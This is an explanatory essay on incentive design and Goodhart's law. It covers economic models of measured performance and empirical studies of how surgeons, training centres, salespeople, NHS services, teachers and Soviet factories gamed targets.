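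Choosing a measure because it correlates strongly with the goal can mislead a principal, as Gibbons (2001) explains in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, drawing on Baker's work. A division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both, but a manager whose pay depends on earnings may still neglect the long run. Likewise, scores and real learning may both be higher in towns where parents hire tutors, so the authority could learn little from the correlation across schools about what teachers will do once it pays for higher scores.

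Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise, but his version of the model assumes an agent who doesn't mind risk, so noise does no harm in it. The table suggests a less general conclusion.

Still, noise may matter less in practice than the formula implies. If the formula is right, employers should offer weaker incentives in jobs with more uncertain results. Canice Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reviews studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises, which have not reliably found this pattern and have sometimes found the opposite. Perhaps people mind risky pay less than the model assumes, or uncertain jobs differ in some other way that makes incentives more useful.

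Poor alignment does more harm when tasks compete, a case this model leaves out. With the earlier k of ½ and both skills worth the same, the arithmetic test then yields only a quarter of the possible surplus instead of half. The broad assessment does better until rσ² reaches 4. Budde's general version of the model allows for such cases. He concludes that principals should compare the effort a measure produces with the effort they want, instead of comparing the measure with the goal. In his own example, the tasks help each other, and a distorted measure is better than a perfectly aligned one if the agent is risk-averse enough, although both have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

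### An experiment in Chinese factories

To test the theory, researchers have to observe the work that the employer doesn't. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks and fitting parts into clock modules. Managers recorded how many units each worker made, but they checked at most 5 percent for quality and didn't record who had made each one. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to a worker.

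Each of the nine sessions lasted about three days. After a first round under normal conditions, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The targets were hard, on average 24 percent above normal output. In one session for which the researchers give figures, the bonus added about 40 percent to a day's pay.

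Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by an estimated 72.4 percent. The second figure sounds more alarming than the average defect rates do. Workers made 0.9 percent of the mistakes they could have made in the first round, 1.2 percent after the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. The rise from 1.2 to 1.6 percent is about a third, and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060). The larger estimate comes from comparing each worker with herself on a logarithmic scale. A quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every record. They report that changing this number doesn't affect the result.

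The trade-off depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. For workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0 percent and defects by 97.0 percent. For workers on piece rates, who earned a set amount for each unit, output rose by only 3.7 percent and defects did not rise significantly. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also reports a significant drop in quality only among the flat-wage workers. The researchers suspect that piece-rate workers were already working near their limit. But the factories chose their own pay systems and the two groups did different jobs, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the letters.

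The bonus may still have been good for business, since output rose even after subtracting the defects. But the experiment alone isn't enough to tell, because the answer depends on what a defect costs. A factory that can cheaply replace a faulty clock might want to keep the bonus, while a factory making alarms might not.

The encouraging letter raised output by about 9 percent over the first round, apparently all among flat-wage workers. Comparing each worker with herself shows no significant rise in defects from the letter. So these workers could speed up somewhat without becoming careless, but they did become careless when the extra units earned them money.

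Many other studies have found little or no trade-off. Hossain and List had earlier offered bonuses for quantity in one of the same factories, on jobs where managers could see the quality of the work. Quality did not suffer. In Kenya and India, teachers whose pay depended on some results improved those results without apparent harm to other results. When a journal paid its reviewers to meet a deadline, they sent their reports sooner, and their recommendations were just as good. The editor knew who had made each recommendation. The only drawback was that the reviewers' reports to the authors, which were anonymous, became slightly shorter.

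Hong and colleagues think the difference depends on what the principal can see. Reviewers care about their reputation with the editor, and a factory worker cares what a long-term employer thinks of her, even if neither earns anything extra for quality. In the Fujian jobs, nobody could tell who had made a bad clock. This explanation fits most of the results, though the studies also differ in their tasks, workers and reward sizes. It suggests that a principal that can't tie rewards to quality can still help protect it at little expense by checking the work, and perhaps publishing what it finds.

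### What the models leave out

A teacher's enjoyment of her work plays only a small part in these models. Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why she teaches at all on a flat salary, but they assume that her tastes are fixed and that any teacher the authority might hire would share them. Chaigneau (2026) lets tastes differ between candidates. In his model, firms do best when they hire managers who already lean toward whatever is hardest to measure, then offer strong rewards for the work that is easier to measure. He thinks this may be why some companies with environmental and social commitments hire a chief executive who cares about those commitments but barely tie the executive's pay to them.

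The equal compensation principle leads to the same advice. If a teacher would give up $8 to spend an hour teaching reasoning instead of arithmetic because she enjoys it more, the authority can pay her up to $8 an hour for arithmetic before she abandons reasoning. But this works only if the bonus doesn't change how much she enjoys teaching reasoning, and none of these models includes an effect of the reward on what she cares about.

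The models also leave out learning. The agent knows from the start exactly how each action affects the score. Real teachers find out over several years which questions come up and how strictly markers grade the answers, so a measure that looked well aligned in its first year may become less so. The Fujian workers had the bonus for only about a day, so they had little time to discover anything subtler than working faster and less carefully. No one in the models learns from the measure either, so the June test is useless to the authority when b is zero.

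In both models, pay rises by the same amount for every extra point, whereas a target bonus is paid only if the agent reaches the target. Gibbons points out that such a bonus looks very effective in a model where the agent acts only once. But if she can watch her results build up over the year, she can stop early once she reaches the target, like the taxi drivers on rainy days.

Finally, to set b*, the authority in these models has to know what an hour of reasoning is worth, how much each kind of lesson raises the score and how tiring each kind is for the teacher. If the teacher knows better than the authority how tiring each kind is, she can exploit any formula it announces, which is one argument for opacity. She may also know more about the goal and see something valuable to do that is in neither f nor g because the authority had not thought of it.

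## Why does a measure tell you less once it is rewarded?

The education authority uses the June averages both to set bonuses and to find out which classes can calculate and which need help. The averages can become a worse guide to which classes need help even if teachers don't change their lessons.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can diverge from the goal when someone uses it to make choices or influence outcomes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial kind requires anyone to act strategically.

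### Selecting on luck

Suppose classes differ in how well they can calculate, with a variance of 1. The June average is that skill plus noise, such as flu or lucky questions, which also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to skill. One class scores two units above the average. It may be very good, or it may be fairly good and lucky. Skill and luck vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the two units. If both follow bell curves, the general formula is:

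expected skill = score × var(skill) / (var(skill) + var(noise)) = 2 × ½ = 1

Here we count both skill and score from their averages. The class is probably only one unit better than average, though nobody has cheated.

The gap grows as the authority becomes more selective. If it picks the top scorer out of 200 classes as a model for the others, that class's score will typically be about 3.9 units above average and its skill about 1.9. The most skilled class would typically be 2.7 units above average, but the authority can't tell which one it is.

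Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids this effect. But an authority that knows the two variances can correct for it by halving every score, and the top scorer is still its best bet. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. An online critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this effect. That doubt seems right, because the scores exaggerate the differences between classes whether or not anyone rewards them.

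The correction is this simple only when very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose that in one class out of 200, a clerk mixes up the papers with those of much older children, which adds ten units to the average. A class that scores four units above average is still probably about two units better. But a class that scores ten units above average almost certainly got that score because of the clerk's mistake, and its expected skill is only average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm depends on how often the gap between goal and measure is very large, so pushing the measure ever higher may do nothing for the goal (the weak form of the law) or may damage it (the strong form).

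### Extremes, wrong causes and cobras

A relationship that holds over the usual range may fail outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its limit. An insurer that has learned in ordinary weather how much damage goes with each reading will underestimate the damage from a hurricane. Even with a perfect gauge, the insurer can make the same error if it fitted a straight line to a curve that only looks straight in moderate winds. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than selection on noise, because the relationship can change sharply with little warning.

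The relationship can also break because the principal changes something that does not cause the goal. For example, classes with up-to-date mark books may do better in June because conscientious teachers both keep good records and teach well. If the authority then orders every teacher to update her mark book, the children learn no more than before, and the mark books no longer show which teachers are conscientious. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a subtler case, in which a teacher trains her students in general test-taking skills. Before the training, the students' scores on two tests were correlated partly because some students were better at taking tests. Afterward, one score predicts the other less well.

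Finally, people may respond to the measure in ways that serve their own goals. In a well-known story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "supposed" event.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. Manheim and Garrabrant's account partly supports this objection, since they note that a strategic agent can cause any of the other three breakdowns on purpose. To predict how much we can still learn from a score, we need to know what people want, what they can do to get it and what the reader of the score expects, all of which game theory can model.

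### When some people are better at gaming than others

If every teacher added exactly six points to her class's average, the authority could subtract six and lose no information. It has a problem only if some teachers add two points, others add ten, and it can't tell which is which.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, build a model around this difference. Each person has a *natural action*, which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a *gaming ability*, which determines how cheaply she can go beyond it. Both are private. At the school, the natural action is the average a class would get if nothing depended on the test. Say the authority gives each class a rating, its best estimate of that natural average, and teachers want a high rating. Let η be the natural average, γ the teacher's gaming ability, and β the number of points the rating rises for each point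 on the test. Adding d points by gaming costs the teacher d²/(2mγ), where a larger m makes gaming cheaper for everyone, or equivalently means that everyone cares more about the rating. She gains βd, so she games until the next point would cost as much as it brings in. Her class's score is then:

x = η + mβγ

Suppose η and γ each have variance 1 and are unrelated. If m and β are both 1, half the variation in scores comes from differences in gaming, and a score two units above average again predicts a class only one unit better. If the stakes double, so that m is 2, gaming accounts for four-fifths of the variation, and the score is a much better guide to who can game than to who can calculate. Frankel and Kartik show that, under fairly general assumptions, higher stakes make scores more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

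They also find that showing a person's actions to more observers can make the information worse for those who already had it. For example, if the authority published the June averages for parents, teachers would have more reason to game the test, and the authority might learn less from it than when it kept the results private.

Higher stakes do no damage in this model if everyone has the same gaming ability. They also do no damage in the older signalling model that Michael Spence published in 1973, where people with more of the desired quality find it easier to raise their score. For instance, if classes could gain points only by solving harder problems, strong classes would gain them more easily, and the scores would still rank the classes correctly. Gaming disrupts the ranking because a weak class may have a teacher who is very good at it. Even when everyone games equally well, a limit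 on scores can cause trouble, because if many classes reach 100 out of 100, the authority can't tell the excellent ones from the good ones.

### Reacting less than the data seem to deserve

The authority might try to fix this by checking how well scores predict skill and adjusting the ratings accordingly. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019, published in 2022), a follow-up by Frankel and Kartik, shows that the authority can do better than this.

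Suppose the numbers are the same and m equals 1. Before the scores are rewarded, a class that scores one point higher is one point better, so the authority sets β at 1. Teachers then start to game, and the authority finds that an extra point now predicts only half a point of skill. It cuts β to 0.5, teachers game less, and an extra point predicts 0.8 points of skill. It raises β to 0.8, and the prediction falls to about 0.61. The adjustments shrink until β reaches about 0.68, where an extra point predicts that same amount of skill. Frankel and Kartik call this a *fixed point*, since the authority no longer has a reason to change the rating.

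The fixed point is still not the most accurate rule. Ratings can be wrong because gaming has hidden some differences in skill, or because the authority gives the wrong weight to the scores it sees. The table shows the average squared error from each cause, on a scale where 1 is the error from giving every class the same rating. These figures apply when the authority subtracts the average amount of gaming.

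| Weight β | Error because gaming hides skill | Error from the wrong weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the test) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (most accurate) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (expects no gaming) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

An authority that expects no gaming does no better here than one that ignores the test. At the fixed point, the authority uses the scores as well as it can, so it loses almost nothing by lowering β slightly. But a lower β leads teachers to game less, which makes the scores more informative, and this gain is larger than the loss. The authority should keep lowering β until the gain from a further reduction equals the loss, at about 0.59.

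This works only if the authority can commit to the weight of 0.59. Once teachers have responded to that weight and the scores are in, an extra point on the score predicts about 0.74 points of skill. The authority will be tempted to use 0.74 instead, which would make that year's ratings more accurate. But teachers who expect this will game more from the start, and the authority will end up back at a weight of 0.68.

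Competition makes the commitment harder still. If a single college gives admission test scores less weight than they seem to deserve, it admits students less accurately but barely reduces cramming, because students still cram for all the other colleges. Banks that use credit scores face the same problem. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect admissions to become less accurate as colleges compete more. A large search engine has a better chance of reducing gaming, because websites adapt to its rules in particular. For competitive markets, they suggest that a government could step in, or that colluding firms would also give the measure less weight.

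In this example, the commitment reduces the error by only about a tenth. Frankel and Kartik show that it can help far more when the people who are best at gaming have the least of the desired quality. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the best weight and the fixed point both shrink toward zero as gaming gets easier, but the best weight never falls below about 79 percent of the fixed point.

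The model covers only rules in which the rating rises by the same amount for every point. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge in a 2020 presentation that other rules would typically do better, but argue that simple ones are easier to verify and commit to.

The advice to react less also assumes that gaming is useless and that the reader doesn't care about the ability to game. A college may well care, since a student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in her courses. With the numbers used here, if that ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the college wants to know, the college should react more strongly than at the fixed point. The advice can also reverse if the extra effort is valuable, as when cramming teaches the children something. If the authority wants to spare teachers the effort of gaming, it has another reason to react less.

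*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) studies the case in which people who change their measured features may also change the outcome. The evaluator experiments with a series of scoring rules and observes how people respond. It can then look for the rule that best predicts people's outcomes or the one that encourages people to improve most, and the paper gives a separate method for each. These aims can conflict, so an authority that wants children to learn more may have to accept less accurate ratings.

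### Which figures should a score discount?

Most evaluators have more than one measure to use. A credit score, for example, combines the length of a borrower's credit history with the share of her credit limit that she is using. She can lower that share by spreading her spending across several cards, which doesn't make her more likely to repay. She has much less control over the length of her credit history.

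*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019, published 2025) studies how a scoring company should combine such figures into the single score that a bank sees. The company can commit to a formula, but the bank will always use whatever it sees in the way that looks best at the time. If the bank saw all the figures, it would give each one its full weight, and borrowers would respond to those weights. By sending only a total, the company can give an easily gamed figure less weight than the bank would, and the bank can't undo this because it can't separate the figures.

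But the bank must also have reason to take the score at face value. If the company reduced every weight, the bank would notice that a one-point difference in score means more than one point of creditworthiness, and would scale the scores back up. So the company has to give some figures too little weight and others too much.

Ball finds that a figure should be discounted more heavily if borrowers differ more in how easily they can distort it. The discount should also be larger if the figure would be more accurate without distortion, because a more accurate figure influences the score more, so borrowers gain more by distorting it. This discount is relative to the weight the bank would choose after seeing the figures. An accurate figure still gets more weight than an inaccurate one if borrowers differ equally in how easily they can distort the two.

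In one of his examples, two figures are equally accurate, but borrowers vary twice as much in their ability to distort the second. Solving his equations for that case gives these weights and average squared errors, where an error of 1 means that the bank knows nothing about the borrower:

| Arrangement | Weight on figure 1 | Weight on figure 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody distorts anything | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
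| Bank sees both figures | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Bank sees only the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Bank can commit to its decisions | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

If the bank could see both figures after borrowers had responded to the best score, it would prefer weights of about 0.335 and 0.289. But the differences in accuracy are tiny, and even full commitment undoes only about a twentieth of the damage from distortion. The gains may be larger in other cases. Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule designed to account for gaming did better than one that wasn't.

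Ball assumes that borrowers know the formula, that distortion never makes them more creditworthy, and that their ability to distort is unrelated to their creditworthiness. Under these assumptions, he confirms that when the bank sees all the figures, higher stakes make its decisions less accurate unless it can predict how much distortion adds to the total. The bank could do this even if borrowers differ, for example if those who are better at distorting one figure are correspondingly worse at distorting another.

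### When people choose which measures to reveal

In these models, the evaluator already knows what it could measure. But the people doing the work often know of measures the evaluator has never thought of, and whether they mention them depends on what they would gain.

*Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models a principal that offers an agent a price for a task without knowing what it will cost the agent. Suppose a delivery company values each delivery at $11. A delivery costs the driver $1, $4, $8 or $9 in time and trouble, each equally often, and she accepts any job that at least covers her cost. If the company must offer one price for all deliveries, its best choice is $4. The driver then accepts only the $1 and $4 jobs and makes $3 on each $1 job, an average of $0.75 per offer.

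The driver knows that deliveries to buildings without a lift are the ones that cost her $8 or $9. If she tells the company, it will offer $9 for those and still $4 for the rest. Her average gain rises to $1, and the company's average profit rises from $3.50 to $4.50. She may also know how to identify the jobs that cost her $1, for example because the customer lives next door to the depot. If she reveals that, the company will pay only $1 for those jobs and she will gain nothing from any delivery. So she has a reason to tell the company which jobs cost her the most, but not which cost her the least.

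Wang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, in which agents prefer to reveal measures that identify the hardest tasks and conceal measures that identify the easiest. They suggest that a university might tell a government funder how many low-income students it enrols, but not how much it expects from private donors. They also show that an agent may do best to reveal a measure with some noise added, and that this can leave both sides better off than revealing nothing. The company would learn enough to offer more for hard jobs, but not enough to take away everything the driver earns on easy ones.

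The model assumes that an agent who reveals a measure can't lie about it or hide it when it looks bad. Selective disclosure can do much more damage, even when everything disclosed is true. *Identification Design* (2025) considers researchers who choose what to disclose from their data to an objective decision-maker. In some settings, a researcher can bring about any decision they want through a truthful disclosure, whatever the truth is.

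## How do people game measures in practice?

People rarely admit to gaming a measure, so researchers usually have to infer it from records kept for other purposes. The studies below found gaming among surgeons, job-training staff, salespeople, ambulance services and teachers. Besides shifting effort, as in the models, these groups changed which cases counted, when a result counted, which side of a threshold it fell on, or what the record said.

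### Choosing which cases count

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon rates that November. Officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, so that surgeons who took hard cases would not look bad, but they could adjust only for what their records contained. If the records listed two patients as diabetic and the surgeon could see that one was far sicker, she could lower her published death rate by turning that patient away.

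Deaths among bypass patients in New York fell after the report cards came out, which at first looked like a success. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that the share of elderly bypass patients in the two states who died within a year also fell, by about one percentage point relative to other states. But deaths would also fall if surgeons had stopped operating on the sickest people.

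To separate the two explanations, Dranove and colleagues looked at everyone over 65 who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, surgeons can't choose who is in this group, only which of them to operate on. The data covered almost 1.8 million patients from 1987 to 1994. The researchers used each patient's hospital spending in the year before admission as a rough measure of how ill they already were. They then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere.

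Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending rose by 8.5 percent among heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania and by 9.4 percent in the rest of the country, so the patients arriving at hospital had changed in much the same way. Among bypass patients, it fell by 7 percent in the two states and hardly changed elsewhere, because surgeons in those states had shifted toward healthier patients.

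Heart attack patients in the two states had more bypass operations after the report cards came in, but the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients, those who had been in hospital, got no more bypasses, and fewer of them had angioplasty, a less invasive way to open an artery. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4 percent. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Mortality among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the New York report cards took effect, but showed no clear change under the other.

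Some patients probably benefited, because sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have better surgeons. The study also covers at most four years of report cards, so it would miss any gains from weak surgeons slowly improving or no longer performing the operation.

Selection sometimes does less damage. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied firms that the Dutch government paid to find work for unemployed people, as their contracts moved from partial to full payment by results. The firms picked clients who were easier to place, but this had little effect on the programme's outcomes. Full payment by results seems to have led to more placements among the most employable clients, although their jobs did not last longer.

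Law schools can also select students to raise their rank in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which depends partly on students' admission test scores and graduates' employment. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans and staff about how they responded to the rankings. Some schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high scores. Some moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count at the time, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs. Interviews can uncover such tactics but are a poor way to measure how common they are.

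### Moving results to a better date

Staff at American job-training centres could choose the day on which a trainee's employment was measured, though they could not easily fake a job. From 1982, the US Department of Labor oversaw more than 620 local centres that trained poor people for work, with the goal of raising their earnings over the rest of their lives. Measuring that properly meant comparing trainees with similar people who had no training. When the department did this for just 16 centres, it took seven years and cost more than $21 million by one estimate. The department needed a quicker measure for everyday use, so it chose the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Centres that beat their target received a modest budget increase.

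Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how training centres raised their reported employment rate by choosing when to close trainees' cases. Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept unsuccessful trainees' cases open for two or three years after last seeing them, so the department now required centres to close a case once a trainee had gone 90 days without any training. If a trainee had a job when her training ended, centres typically closed her case at once. If she didn't, they waited and closed it as soon as she found work, or on day 90 if she hadn't. If centres had been required to report on the last day of training, their employment rate would have been about 20 percent lower on average.

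This might have been innocent, since a centre could have used the extra weeks to help her find work. The way centres behaved at the end of the financial year is harder to explain like that. By then each centre usually had some idle trainees whose cases it could close now or carry into the next year. Suppose three centres each have a target of 64 percent, have closed 100 cases, and have ten jobless trainees left over:

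| Employed so far | Rate if it holds the ten back | Rate if it closes them now | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 73% | Close them, since it wins the award anyway |
| 66 of 100 | 66% | 60% | Hold them back, to keep the award |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 45% | Close them, since it has lost the award anyway |

Real centres followed this pattern. They closed idle cases sooner when they were doing very well or very badly, and later when they were just above the target, a difference that the trainees' needs would not explain.

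The centres that did this most produced the smallest gains in earnings. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, conclude that gaming harmed the programme's true goal, and they suspect that keeping track of dates took up staff time. However, it is hard to rule out that badly run centres were worse at training and so had more failures to hide.

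In 1990 the department began to measure employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed, which made the exact closing date less important. Courty and Marschke later surveyed managers at some of the centres. Nine of the eleven who answered this part said that staff had begun to monitor former trainees until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes during that period, and staff pressed employers to keep people on. All the managers said that contact stopped after the third month. Help with childcare may well keep someone in work, so this was better than manipulating paperwork, but the centres had mostly shifted their attention from the closing date to the end of the three months.

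Salespeople who sell large software systems to companies can also influence when their deals close. Their commission rate usually rises with the amount they sell in a quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) gives a typical scale: 2 percent for sales of $100,000, 5 percent for $500,000, 8 percent for $1 million and up to 25 percent for $8 million. If the rate applies to everything a salesperson sells that quarter, she earns $50,000 on two $500,000 deals that close in separate quarters, but $80,000 if they close in the same one.

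*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) examines how salespeople at a leading software company timed deals to increase their commissions. According to Kwak's summary in *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), the data covered seven years, 412 salespeople and close to 8,000 deals, at an average price of about $350,000. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less commission the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing earned them more commission, which cost the company 6 to 8 percent of its revenue.

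That figure includes only the scheme's cost. Kwak, who had worked in the industry, points out that the scheme may also make people work harder, perhaps enough to cover the loss. A reader of his article, who had 25 years in the business, blamed executives more than salespeople. Discounts above 30 percent normally need a manager's approval, and managers have their own quarterly targets to meet.

Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, gives further evidence that managers do this, using pay records from 244 firms. Sales managers who were close to their own quota had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's quotas, even when this was worse for the firm. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13 to 15 percent of such decisions about poor performers. A principal that relies on managers to police gaming should therefore check what the managers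 themselves are paid for.

### Landing on the right side of a threshold

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40 percent. The government then made this a key target in its new star ratings, which gave each National Health Service (NHS) organisation a single published score. Managers of badly rated organisations risked public shaming and losing their jobs. By the end of 2002–03, even the worst ambulance service was reaching nearly 70 percent.

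*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines how much of this improvement was real. If a service records its times honestly, a graph of its calls by response time should fall unevenly but without a sudden break, with somewhat fewer calls at nine minutes than at eight. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. An inspectorate concluded that a third of services had "corrected" their times, apparently by recording responses between eight and nine minutes as under eight.

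Ambulance services had other ways to reach the 75 percent target. They decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they classified this way ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. The rules were also unclear about when the clock started. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where one ambulance can reach more people in eight minutes. That would actually make the average response faster, but rural patients would wait longer.

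Hospitals faced a similar threshold in emergency departments, where the government wanted patients to spend no more than four hours. Bevan and Hood list reports of hospitals that brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Hospitals also put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a target of giving emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission.

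Family doctors had to offer appointments within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that many practices had therefore stopped taking bookings further ahead. Patients who wanted to see a doctor the following week had to wait and ring again.

The worst harm Bevan and Hood describe happened to patients whom no target covered. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. As a result, at least 25 patients, and probably more, lost their vision over two years.

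In the United States, the Department of Transportation ranks airlines by the share of their flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. An airline can therefore improve its ranking by hurrying a flight that is about to be 16 minutes late, but not one that is about to be 50 minutes late, even though the second flight's passengers are more likely to miss a connection. Silke Forbes, Mara Lederman and Trevor Tombe, in *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* (2015), examined whether airlines concentrated on flights close to the threshold. Only some did, and whether an airline did so was related to how it managed its staff, including whether it paid them a bonus for a good ranking.

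### Falsifying the record

Unlike hurrying a flight, which at least gets some passengers home sooner, changing a child's answers after a test improves only the score. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used two clues to look for teachers in Chicago's public schools who had done this. The first was a jump in a class's scores one year followed by a fall the next, which is less likely when the gain comes from good teaching. The second was an odd pattern in the answer sheets, such as a run of identical answers from many children who otherwise answered quite differently. Either clue could arise by chance, but classes with both were far more common than chance would explain.

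Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary school classrooms each year. Cheating became more common in response to fairly small changes in incentives. In 2002, the school system retested some of the classes under tighter supervision. Scores fell sharply in classes that their method had flagged, but held up in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers. Researchers who infer gaming from statistics rarely get such direct confirmation.

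The estimate is a minimum, because the method would miss a teacher who changed only a few answers. It also implies that teachers in the great majority of classrooms did not cheat seriously, even though they had a motive and access to the answer sheets.

Later scandals suggest that Chicago wasn't unusual. IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) describes how allegations of cheating on tests in Atlanta in 2009 led the school superintendent and 35 teachers and principals to resign. In 2014, managers at US veterans' hospitals turned out to have manipulated records to meet a 14-day target for appointments. In both cases, staff considered the target impossible to meet honestly.

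Auditors in England found deliberate falsification less often than error. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine NHS organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the changes looked deliberate, but junior staff had made others by following an established but incorrect procedure. In 2002, the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

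### Soviet planning and the nail factory

For some 60 years, Soviet planners gave every state enterprise an output target and rewarded or punished its managers accordingly. Bevan and Hood, drawing on the economic historians Alec Nove and Joseph Berliner, describe three kinds of gaming that the planners never eliminated.

The *ratchet effect* came from basing each year's target on the previous year's output. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tons but could produce 125. If it produces 125, it earns praise this year but gets a target of 125 next year, which leaves no room for a broken machine or a late coal delivery. Nove observed that a wise director would therefore produce 105 percent of the plan but never 125 percent. The planners would then lose the other 20 tons and not learn that the factory could have produced them.

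Planners could avoid the ratchet by giving every factory the same target, whatever it had produced before. But then weak factories might give up or cheat, and strong ones could relax once they had reached the target. This is the *threshold effect*. English ambulance services all had a target of 75 percent, and they mostly aimed to reach it but not exceed it. Bevan and Hood point out that attempts to reduce either effect tend to make the other worse.

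Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the third kind, *output distortion*. Factories produced whatever the plan counted and neglected the rest, especially quality. In the best-known story, a nail factory with a target in tons makes a few enormous, useless nails. In some versions, planners then switch to counting nails, and the factory makes millions of tiny ones.

The story of a Soviet factory meeting its target with one giant nail seems to come from a cartoon, not a real factory. Nove, in *The Problem of "Success Indicators" in Soviet Industry* (1958), describes the cartoon, from the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, in which a director points to a gigantic nail hanging in his workshop and announces that the month's plan has been fulfilled. The underlying problem was real, though. Nove also reports that Soviet sheet steel, sheet glass and paper were made too thick and heavy when their targets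 were in tons. These products were wasteful but still usable, unlike the nail.

Planners failed to stop this partly because the officials who supervised factories were judged on the same output figures, so they tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it. Bevan and Hood suspect something similar in England, where no one systematically audited the data behind the star ratings. A minister who has promised shorter waits has little to gain from discovering that some of the reported reductions are false.

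### Where researchers looked for gaming and found little

The same English targets are also the best evidence that a precise target can work. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3 percent did, even though more people came in. Waits for planned operations fell too. Official figures show that in March 2003 hardly anyone in England had been waiting more than a year. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings, and 10, 16 and 22 percent of patients on their lists, respectively, had waited that long. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, had "no doubt" that the English approach had worked.

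In *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), Carol Propper and colleagues tested whether hospitals had achieved these shorter waits by neglecting something else. They compared England with Scotland and analyzed data on individual English hospitals. The targets did shorten waits, and they found no sign that hospitals had taken effort away from less closely watched work or sent patients home in worse health.

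In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman looked for gaming of the four-hour target. Using data on all 155 English hospital organisations with emergency departments, they tested for the side effects critics had predicted, including neglect of other work and tricks that made waits look shorter than they were. They found large improvements between 2003 and 2006, and no evidence of any of the side effects.

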